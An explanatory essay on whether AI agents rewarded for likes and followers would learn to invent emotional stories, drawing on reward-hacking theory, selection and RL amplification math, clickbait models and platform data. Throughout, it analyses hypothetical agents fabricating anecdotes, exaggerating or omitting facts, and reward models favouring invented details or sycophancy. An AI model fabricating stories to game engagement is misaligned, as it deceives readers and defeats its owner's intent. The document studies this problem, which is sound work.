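# Would AI agents rewarded for engagement learn to fabricate emotional stories?

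## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as reading pages, running code and publishing text, and to choose its next action based on the results. Language models now write advertisements and chat with people in social apps, and agents built on them run accounts on social networks. The people in charge often judge the results by clicks, likes and followers. The question is whether an agent rewarded for these measures would learn to invent emotional stories and present them as true.

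Suppose an owner gives an agent a social network account and tells it to gain followers. The agent has spent the past hour sorting the owner's old photographs with a small script, which crashed once and finished the job after the owner restarted it. The agent has nothing else to report, but it can see which posts drew the most likes, and it can write fluently about anything. It could post a note about sorting the photos, or it could make up a story that one of them was the last ever taken of the owner's mother and that the owner wept. At least one person has given an agent roughly this task on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

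### Engagement, proxies and reward hacking

Engagement means the audience reactions a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments, new followers and viewing time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it slightly more narrowly, as user behaviors that arise in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. The correlation is loose because a user might reply to a post out of anger, as *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

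Platforms rely on engagement anyway. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, goals such as revenue or contented users give an algorithm no guidance about which post to show one person at one moment, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. Proxies can go wrong. When YouTube ranked videos by click rate, clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and in 2012 the company switched to expected viewing time.

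Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control, in which a group of self-driving cars is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars end up blocking the on-ramps of a highway. The cars on the ramp do not move at all, but traffic already on the highway moves freely, so the average rises.

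*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the proxy. Hacking occurs when optimization systematically shifts a model toward outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*.

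*Correlated Proxies* defines hacking as optimizing a proxy and ending with less true reward than a base policy achieves. In the traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving. For an agent with a social media account, the matching comparison is the base rate, which is how often the model makes things up before anyone optimizes it for engagement. Language models make things up even without that optimization, so an invented story in an agent's feed is weak evidence about the effect of likes until somebody has counted how many such stories the same model writes without likes.

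Whether an invented story is a hack depends on what the owner wants. If the owner wants an honest reputation and is using followers as a proxy for it, the story about the mother defeats the purpose. It isn't a hack if the owner wants only followers, because the owner gets what they asked for, though the story harms readers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) treats the second case as typical: disinformation harms the public, and the organization that deployed the model may answer for it only if a court finds it liable.

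### Three routes from engagement to behavior

Engagement can shape what an agent's readers see without changing the agent. In this process, called selection, software known as a recommender system decides which existing posts each user sees. Stray and colleagues describe the usual steps. Moderation removes forbidden items. A fast filter then cuts a pool of perhaps billions down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a ranking model scores each one, and a last pass adjusts the list for qualities such as variety.

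The scoring step is where engagement comes in. In its documentation for the For You feed, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability a neural network predicts for each post and user, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author. The score is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. None of the fifteen actions is a judgment about truth, though a report from a suspicious reader comes close. Suppose the photo-sorting agent writes ten posts, nine dull and true and one invented. If the ranking favors the invented one, most readers will know the agent mainly from that post, even though it still invents only one post in ten.

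Training, by contrast, changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers its output depends on. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts those weights using selected examples or rewards. An unpublished draft has no likes to count, so developers often build a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well a text will score.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Meta for AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in wording, with the same image, title and target audience, and marked the ad with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained the reward model on these pairs to give each text a score r, so that text A beats text B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are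 equal, A has a 50 percent chance of beating B, and if A leads by one point, its chance is about 73 percent. They then fine-tuned the language model to write text with a high r. They penalized it for differing greatly from the starting model and, because it tended to write ads that were too long, for length.

Advertisers want purchases, but these are so rare that they make a noisy signal, so the click rate was itself a proxy. AdLlama does leave a person in the process, since an advertiser has to select a suggested text before Facebook shows it to anyone.

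Developers also train chat models for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each generation was meant to raise engagement further, though not every one did. The main reward was based on how trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. To help pick training examples, the developers also predicted whether a real user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs up.

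Neither of those systems runs an account. Walter, a prototype described in *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025), comes closer because it uses real likes, reposts and replies on Bluesky to train a model to write social media posts. It compares each past post with its author's recent average, so ten likes count for more on a small account than on a large one. It then rewards the model for drafts similar in meaning to past posts that did well. El and Zou instead use language models to simulate the audience. In their social media task, the model drafts two posts about the same news article, twenty simulated readers with different personas each pick the one they prefer, and the model trains on the majority's choice.

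An agent can also pursue followers with its weights frozen. It receives an instruction, posts something, sees the number of likes and takes that number into account when writing its next post. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) call this regime "agentic in-context learning" in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* The only thing that changes is the growing transcript that the model reads before each action. If the agent keeps notes ("personal stories did well on Tuesday"), it can use what it learned in later sessions.

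*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a more organized version. One language model performs a task under written instructions, and a second reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes new instructions. The new instructions stay in the pool of candidates if they raise the average reward on the same batch of tasks. The weights stay fixed, but the behavior can change a good deal. Here, too, what is learned is written in ordinary language, so a person can find it and delete it.

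Strictly speaking, an agent learns only when training makes a lasting change to the model itself, though Wu and colleagues use "learning" more loosely. If the owner erased the notes, removed the instruction about followers and restarted the agent, a habit of inventing stories that came from fine-tuning could remain, but one that depended on the transcript would disappear. Readers could not tell from the posts alone which kind of habit the agent had.

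An agent might also invent a story without having learned anything from engagement, for example in its first post, before it has received any likes. Its underlying model was trained on many stories that people wrote for other people, and an instruction to gain followers may be enough to make it write a similar one.

### What counts as making something up

Several different things can go wrong with a post, and some emotional posts have nothing wrong with them. The hour of photo sorting could give rise to any of these:

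| Kind of post | What the agent writes | How it departs from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | One picture was the last ever taken of the owner's mother, and the owner wept. | There was no such picture and nobody wept. |
| Exaggeration | The sorting took a whole weekend. | It took an hour. |
| Omission | The script started, and here is the finished album. | Readers conclude that the script ran without help. |
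| Labeled fiction | The story about the mother, under the heading "A short story". | It does not mislead, since readers know it is invented. |

Fabrication is presenting an invented event, detail or experience as true. Exaggeration is overstating a real fact, and omission is leaving out true information in a way that gives readers a wrong impression. All three can be identified by comparing a text with the facts, without showing that a language model intended to deceive anyone, which would be much harder to establish.

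A post can also become more emotional while staying complete and true, as in "Forty years of one family went past in an hour, apart from the minute when the script crashed and the owner had to restart it." So warmer, sadder or angrier writing under engagement optimization is evidence only of a change in tone. Finding out whether the writing also became less complete, or false, takes separate measurements that are harder to make. In El and Zou's social media task, the news article supplies the facts, so a checker can compare the post with it. A post about an agent's own day has no such document, and in this example only the owner knows that the sorting took an hour.

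### Three questions in place of one

Evidence can get a grip on the problem once it is in pieces:

- Do emotional stories earn more engagement than other posts?
- Does a false story earn more than a true one told equally well?
- Does an agent optimized for engagement find the false version and keep producing it?

Even if emotional stories get more engagement, that alone gives a writer with a moving true story no reason to lie, because the writer can simply tell it. Comparing a false story with an equally well-told true one isolates what falsehood itself adds, such as a stranger event or a neater ending. But even if falsehood adds nothing, the photo-sorting agent still has a motive of sorts to fabricate, because it has no equally good true story. It can either invent a tearjerker or write a note about a script, and it loses nothing by inventing. Studies that pair true and false stories of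 matching quality leave out this shortage of good true stories.

As for finding the false version, selection among drafts can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. Take El and Zou's arrangement of two drafts and one winner, with made-up numbers. Say that a share p of the model's drafts contain a fabrication, and that a fabricated draft beats a true one with probability q. The share of fabrications among the winners is then

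p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p at 2 percent and q at 60 percent, this comes to about 2.4 percent. A model that trained on the winners and copied their mix would fabricate slightly more than before, and further rounds would raise the share again. If q is exactly one half, the share doesn't change. If p is zero, the share stays at zero whatever the audience likes, because there are no fabricated stories to select. The base rate p is also the baseline for measuring any change.

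An agent that tries a false version of a story may not keep it. Readers who notice the invention may unfollow the account, and a modest gain in likes may not be enough to overcome the model's earlier training toward honesty.

The evidence on these questions comes from theory, data on ranking systems, real cases and experiments involving human writers, language models trained on audience reactions, and agents working on real platforms. No single study settles the matter, and most directly address only one of the three questions.

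## What theory predicts when truth is not part of the reward

If an agent's reward counts only likes, a true story and an invented one with the same number of likes get the same reward. Whether inventing stories increases the agent's reward depends partly on how many good true stories it has.

### A shortage of true stories

Suppose every true anecdote has an appeal between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. An agent with a single anecdote can expect an appeal of 50. An agent with several can post the best one. On average, n anecdotes split the range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the best anecdote lies one gap below the top, so its expected appeal is

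100n/(n + 1)

This comes to 83 for five anecdotes and 98 for fifty. An agent that invents can always reach about 100, so inventing adds 50 points for an agent with one anecdote, 17 for an agent with five and 2 for an agent with fifty. The agent with the fewest anecdotes gains the most from inventing, even though readers in this example don't prefer falsehood.

Frequent posting makes the shortage worse. An agent with five anecdotes and five posts to write has to use all of them, so its posts average 50. If it had fifty anecdotes to choose from, its five best would average 94. An agent that posts every hour about sorting photographs will soon run out of anecdotes.

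The assumption that invented stories reach 100 may be too generous. If a model's inventions are bland and average 80, they still beat a single true anecdote but lose to the best of five. Appeal may also have no maximum. Some true stories are so strange that readers would dismiss them as invented unless they saw proof, and a writer with a lot of material may find one.

An agent with many true stories to choose from could mislead by omission instead of fabrication. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who has a set of informative signals about the world and passes one to a receiver the sender wants to influence. A sender with many anecdotes will essentially choose the most extreme one, despite almost certainly having another that is close to the truth. Similarly, an agent with access to forty years of family email would have little need to make up a quarrel, because it could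 post the worst real one and leave out the reconciliation.

### The risk of exposure

Readers may find out that a story is false. If G is the expected gain from inventing it, d the chance of exposure and L the loss that exposure brings, fabrication pays when

G > d × L

Suppose an agent loses 200 points, the value of two perfect posts, if it is caught inventing an anecdote. The agent with one real anecdote gains 50 points by inventing another, so it breaks even at a 25 percent chance of exposure. The break-even chance is about 8 percent for an agent with five anecdotes and 1 percent for an agent with fifty. A 10 percent risk would deter the agents with five and fifty anecdotes, but the agent with one would still be better off lying.

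For an agent writing about its own day, d is probably small, since often only the owner could contradict it. L may be small too, because a new account has few followers to lose and the owner can open another. If a developer trains the agent on likes from a post's first day and readers discover the lie in the second week, the reward doesn't include the loss, so training proceeds as if L were zero.

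*How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (2024) models two competing news sources that weigh the influence they gain from misinformation against the credibility they lose. When one source spreads more misinformation, the other's best response can be to spread more as well. The equilibrium has excessive misinformation when influence outweighs credibility. That weighting is an assumption of the model, so the result doesn't measure how much credibility real sources lose.

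According to the condition above, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 points deters as well as a 10 percent chance of losing 100, as the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence also implies. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the training of small language models. A reward model scored most answers, but a random audit sometimes replaced its score with that of two stronger reward models and fined the answer if the first score had been far too high. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit probability from 2 to 20 percent increased the rate at which separate judge models preferred the trained model's answers by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large fines did barely better than no audits. A likely reason is that training adjusts a model only in response to penalties that actually occur, and rare ones give it few examples.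 The audits measured general quality, not truth in particular, but the results suggest that frequent small penalties for fabrication would restrain an agent in training more than rare, severe ones.

### How reward training spreads a rare habit

An agent doesn't have to calculate any of this for training to favor invention. Developers commonly train a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If training reached the best possible solution, each output would have

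new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the model close to where it started.

Take a model that fabricates in 2 percent of its posts, and suppose that every fabricated post earns the same amount more than every true one. The odds of fabrication start at 2 to 98. If the advantage equals one β, training multiplies the 2 by e, about 2.72, which gives 5.4 to 98, or 5.3 percent. Other advantages work the same way:

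| Reward advantage of fabricated posts | Share starting from 2 percent | Share starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −1β | 0.75 percent | 0.4 in a million |
| 0 | 2 percent | 1 in a million |
| 1β | 5.3 percent | 2.7 in a million |
| 3β | 29 percent | 20 in a million |
| 5β | 75 percent | 148 in a million |

The effect of a reward advantage depends heavily on how common the behavior was in the original model. A one-β advantage would raise a behavior that starts at 50 percent by 23 points, to 73 percent, but one that starts at 2 percent by only about 3 points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for this shift in the case of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, though its β is the inverse of the one here. The shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's original share, so a behavior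 that the original model almost never shows becomes only slightly more common.

An advantage of three β can be a small difference in reward, because β can be tiny. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.005, with rewards measured in standard deviations. They asked their models about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, towns and companies. One of their reward models scored answers with invented details at least 0.46 standard deviations above answers that admitted uncertainty. That is 92 β, enough for the formula to predict fabrication practically every time, whatever the base rate in the table. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and may not reach that rate.

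Wang and colleagues trained models against two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One rewarded confident specifics, and the models trained on it fabricated more often than before. The other rewarded a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and the models trained on it fabricated less often but also stopped answering many ordinary questions. So when truth is left out of the reward, whether fabrication rises or falls depends on what the reward favors instead and whether inventing things supplies it.

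The calculation above gave all fabricated posts the same score, but in practice most might be clumsy and a few superb. If every true post scores 0, nine in ten fabrications score −1 and the rest score 3, the average fabrication scores −0.6, worse than a true post. Under weak optimization, with β at 10, the share of fabrications falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9 percent. Under stronger optimization, with β at 1, it rises to 4.6 percent, because the exponential gives the rare successes much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the average gap in reward decides the direction of change under weak optimization, but a few extreme scores can reverse it under strong optimization.

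They also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts which behavior becomes more common. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses per question grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the others. The same mathematics applies to inventing a story, although that is a different behavior from agreeing with a mistake.

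### Picking the better of two posts

For El and Zou's arrangement of two drafts and one winner, the formula given earlier replaces the exponential. With p as the share of drafts that contain a fabrication and q as the probability that a fabricated draft beats a true one, the share among the winners is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

Here p² is the chance that both drafts are fabricated, and the rest is the chance that exactly one is fabricated and that one wins. When p is small, p² is negligible and each round multiplies the share by about 2q. Since q can't exceed 1, one round can at most double the share. Even if readers chose the fabricated story every time, 2 percent would become just under 4 percent.

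A rare habit can still become common over repeated rounds. If the model copies the winners' mix exactly and q stays at 60 percent, the share of fabrications rises from 2 percent to 11 percent after ten rounds and passes one half after twenty-one. If fabrications always win, the share passes one half in the sixth round.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this loop for any number of options. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favorite, and one public dataset consists of such favorites. When a model is trained on choices among K options, each round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K, which means less than two for pairs and less than four for Midjourney.

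With very many options, one round of choosing becomes equivalent to reward training with β equal to 1, and t rounds become equivalent to training with β equal to 1/t. Suppose fabricated drafts have a one-point advantage, which gives them a 73 percent chance of winning a pair. One round of choosing between two drafts raises their share from 2 to 2.9 percent. With unlimited drafts, one round raises it to 5.3 percent, the figure in the table for one β, and three rounds raise it to 29 percent.

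Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained only on its own winning drafts ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those it could already produce at the start. Mixing in other data limits this effect. Suppose half of each round's training data comes from the original model, which fabricates 2 percent of the time, and the other half from the winning drafts. If a fabricated draft beats a truthful one 60 percent of the time (q = 60 percent), the share of fabrications levels off at about 2.5 percent. Even with q at 100 percent, it levels off near 14 percent.

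Holding q fixed is a simplification. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, which changes where the process settles. Readers who have seen forty posts about a dead mother's last photograph may scroll past the next one, which would lower q. Or they might get used to drama and find true posts duller, which would raise it.

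### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

Invented stories also compete with other people's posts. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model at least two creators who each make one piece of content. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how many gaming tricks, such as sensational headlines, to use. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks and skip anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each user the most engaging piece that the user would accept. A creator's payoff is 1 if the platform shows its piece and 0 if not, minus the effort of making it in either case.

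In the simplest version, with a user's tolerance for tricks written as t,

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α
engagement = quality + tricks
creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here α is what a user gets from a piece that took no effort, and γ (at least 0 and below 1) is how much effort tricks take relative to quality.

In this model, creators who add tricks also add quality, because they lose the user if quality doesn't make up for the tricks. If t and α are both 1, a piece with one unit of tricks needs no quality, but a piece with three units needs two units of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and tricks cost something, pieces with more tricks have at least as much quality.

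A test for the same pattern on Twitter used survey ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed as a measure of tricks, and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two measures had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the feeds ranked by engagement. But likes are a form of engagement, so the result could just mean that anger attracts likes.

In the model, making tricks more expensive lowers the average quality of what users consume when the users are identical. Competition still forces creators to use tricks, and these now take up more of their spending.

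Engagement ranking can leave users worse off than picking posts at random. If tricks take no effort, all users are alike and α is positive, creators ranked by engagement keep adding tricks until a user is barely willing to look, so the benefit to users falls to zero. Under random recommendation, neither tricks nor quality improves a creator's chances, so creators make no effort and users still get α. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is strictly worse for identical users whenever α is positive, even when tricks take effort. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either method. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them. In a related version of the model based on viewing time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two groups of users in which engagement ranking beats random recommendation, and others in which it does worse.

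Fabrication fits this model only partly. Inventing a story takes little effort, while fact-checking, the paper's example of quality, takes a lot of time. But the model assumes that users can see exactly how many tricks a piece contains before they decide whether to look at it. Someone reading about the mother's last photograph can see that the post is sentimental, but not that the photograph never existed. In the model, quality rises along with clickbait because creators have to make up for the tricks that drive users away. A lie drives nobody away until it is discovered, so the creator would have no need to make up for it with better content.

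### What likes leave out

Even a platform that only wants to make its users happy can go wrong by relying on engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it.

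Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability s. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep the user scrolling, with probability m at each item. The authors call these qualities span and moreishness. The expected number of items in a session is

1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

The first term is the number of items the thoughtful side wanted, and the second is the number of extra items. Suppose each wanted item adds 1 to the user's net benefit and each extra item subtracts 1 because it wastes time. With s at 0.8 and m at 0, a session lasts 5 items and the user's benefit is 5. If better content raises s to 0.9, both double to 10. If s stays at 0.8 and more addictive content raises m to 5/6, the session still lasts 10 items, but the benefit drops to zero.

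The platform sees the same doubling in both cases. If it then makes the content slightly more addictive, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. In other cases moreishness and value rise together, and more engagement means happier users up to a point.

A reader deceived by an invented story may have no such inner conflict. Both sides of the reader can be glad to have read about the mother's photograph, and regret comes only if the reader learns that it was made up. Because a like reflects how the reader felt while believing the story, even an owner who could perfectly separate chips from salad could not tell a true post from a false one by its likes.

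Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In general, if two tasks compete for a worker's attention, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the other.

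Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to pay no bonus when a customer can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless, and that the contractor is willing to do some amount of work for a fixed fee and to divide the time as the customer asks. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, and the job loses its value. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the same reasoning may explain why a magazine pays a freelancer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary. By analogy, an owner who cares about truth but can't check it would leave likes out of the agent's reward.

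Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. Each quality of an output has a weight w, its true importance to the developer, and the ones that the evaluation measures also have a reward weight r. The agent behaves as if the weights were

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than what the developer really wants, drives an agent's behavior. Suppose appeal is measured, truth is not, and all the weights are 1. If quality grows with the square root of effort, an ideal agent splits its effort equally between appeal and truth. With λ at 0.5, truth gets 20 percent of the effort, and with λ at 0.9 it gets 1 percent. Wang and Huang prove that some underinvestment in unmeasured qualities is inevitable under their assumptions. The amount depends on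 λ, which they treat as something to estimate from behavior.

They also argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate, because each pair of tools can create something new to check. For the photo-sorting agent, one such check is whether the post matches what the script did. Ten tools make 45 pairs. If a fixed fraction of these pairs matters and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities the evaluation covers shrinks toward zero.

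The theory of divided effort mainly predicts that an agent will neglect truth, which is different from fabricating. A teacher who skips creative writing to practice test questions is neglecting part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who went further and passed students the answers to a state test. For a language model, though, neglect may easily lead to fabrication. An agent that doesn't read the script's log still has to write something about how the script ran, and it is fabricating if it presents a plausible guess as fact.

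The conflict between tasks is also an assumption. If reading the log turned up details that made the post funnier, rewarding likes would encourage accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a bonus for the measurable task becomes more attractive when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier.

### The number that theory cannot supply

Each of these calculations depends on a fact about audiences. The table uses the reward advantage of fabricated posts, and the count of winning drafts uses q. Mathematics can't determine whether falsehood increases engagement, or by how much.

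Training favors invention to the extent that a model's invented drafts earn more reward than the true drafts it would otherwise write. This difference can be large even if being false adds nothing to a story's reward, as it was for the agent with one anecdote.

Small differences in q have large effects over time. If fabrications start at 2 percent of the model's output, a q of 60 percent raises them past half in twenty-one rounds, while a q of 45 percent reduces them to about 0.2 percent.

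## What engagement ranking has favored on real platforms

Platforms and publishers have recorded how audiences reacted to millions of posts and headlines, so field data can give a rough idea of how much engagement emotion and falsehood attract. This is the reward an agent would face, but the data can't show how the agent would respond to it, because a recommender system only chooses among stories that somebody else has written.

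### Clicks and shares reward different emotions

The cleanest evidence on tone comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for its clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks, and used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. Because the competing headlines all led to the same story, the comparison separates the effect of the wording from that of the events.

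In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one experiment, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10 percent, while a headline for the same story with the words "Incredibly Troubling" had a rate of 0.66 percent.

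Audience size determines whether such a small effect can steer an optimizer. The headlines averaged about 3,800 views each. With so few views, the winner is mostly a matter of chance, and a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise identical rival only about 55 percent of the time. With a million views each, it would win about 97 percent of the time. So q, the probability that one version beats another, depends on how many readers see each version as well as on what they like. A large platform can therefore detect and reward a preference too slight for an agent with forty followers to notice.

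Words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with joy or fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which used the same archive, also found that negative emotion words raised clicks. It found that pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", which are common in personal anecdotes, raised clicks too, while "we" lowered them.

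In 22 percent of the archive's tests, Upworthy's site may not have assigned headlines at random, probably because a server kept showing everyone the same version until its stored copy expired. Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, reports that both research teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly the same results.

About a fifth of the nearly 7,000 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page in the autumn of 2008 reached the paper's most e-mailed list, which reflects what readers shared and not necessarily what they clicked on. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the list, and sad articles were less likely to. An increase of one standard deviation in anger raised an article's chance by about 34 percent, while the same increase in sadness lowered it by about 16 percent. These figures account for how long the article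 stayed in a prominent position.

A small experiment with 47 people also found that sadness made readers less willing to share a story. Everyone read about a woman relearning how to grip after her hands were injured, either in the September 11 attacks or in a fall down the stairs at her office. Readers of the September 11 version, which was sadder, rated their willingness to share it at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the other version.

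Robertson and colleagues suggest that the two behaviors differ because reading is private and sharing is public, so people who share also think about how it makes them look. In the findings on sharing, positive articles did better than negative ones on the New York Times list, but *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the opposite for links people post on social networks.

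The stories an agent learns to write may therefore depend on which reaction is rewarded. A sad story about the last photograph of the owner's mother might get more clicks, while an infuriating one about a photo lab that threw away the negatives might get more shares.

### False rumors on Twitter

The best-known evidence on falsehood comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Each chain began with a tweet making a claim that fact-checking organizations had investigated. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

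People who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so famous accounts don't explain why those claims spread more. After adjusting for followers, account age, activity and verified status, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Automated accounts sped up the spread of both about equally.

A higher rate of sharing compounds. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average. The whole chain then averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 shares. If the rate is 70 percent higher, at 0.85, the chain averages 6.7 shares. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) describes a reanalysis by Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander that supports this explanation. They matched true and false stories that had reached the same number of people and found that the chains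 looked alike. False stories spread further because people were more likely to pass them on, not because they took a different path through the network.

Vosoughi and colleagues proposed novelty as a reason false rumors spread more than true ones. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of the rumors each user retweeted with those of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumors differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy, anticipation and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets.

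If false stories spread further because they were more novel, being false may not have helped by itself. An equally surprising true story might have spread just as far, and the study didn't match stories for surprise. But someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as they like, so novelty would be another quality that true stories more often lack.

A common objection is that fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so a dataset of fact-checked claims can miss news that is true, undisputed and hugely popular, such as a royal wedding. To test for this bias, Vosoughi and colleagues had students check 13,240 further chains that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But an algorithm for detecting rumors had selected those chains, so undisputed news was probably still missing. The finding is best read as a comparison of true and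 false rumors. Personal anecdotes are a different kind of post, because few readers would think of checking them.

The study also mainly measured what users chose to share. Twitter showed tweets newest first for most of the years studied, so engagement ranking can explain only part of the result.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) compares accounts on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got about 10 times as much engagement per post, relative to follower count, as credible accounts did. On YouTube, they got about 11 times as much. The figure for X was about 4 in the previous measurement, from spring 2025, although Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) originally put it at about 5.

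These ratios are large, but they compare very different publishers. An account that regularly spreads health myths may also be angrier than a newspaper and have more devoted followers, so its true posts might do well too. The ratios therefore can't show how much engagement an account would gain by replacing a true post with a false one.

Audience growth is the more relevant measure for an agent told to gain followers. Science Feedback found no statistically significant difference in growth between the two groups of accounts on most platforms, but on X the audiences of low-credibility accounts grew about 3.5 times as fast as those of the other group.

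### What the ranking adds to users' own choices

An angry feed might just reflect whom a person follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered audit of Twitter with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

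People whose tweets the algorithm picked seemed angrier than those whose tweets appeared in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also seemed sadder and more anxious, by about half as much. Among political tweets, 62 percent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 percent. After reading the algorithm's picks, participants felt worse about their political opponents. They reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness, so the ranking seems to have favored emotion in general as well as outrage.

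Overall, participants preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological timeline by only 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological timeline's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

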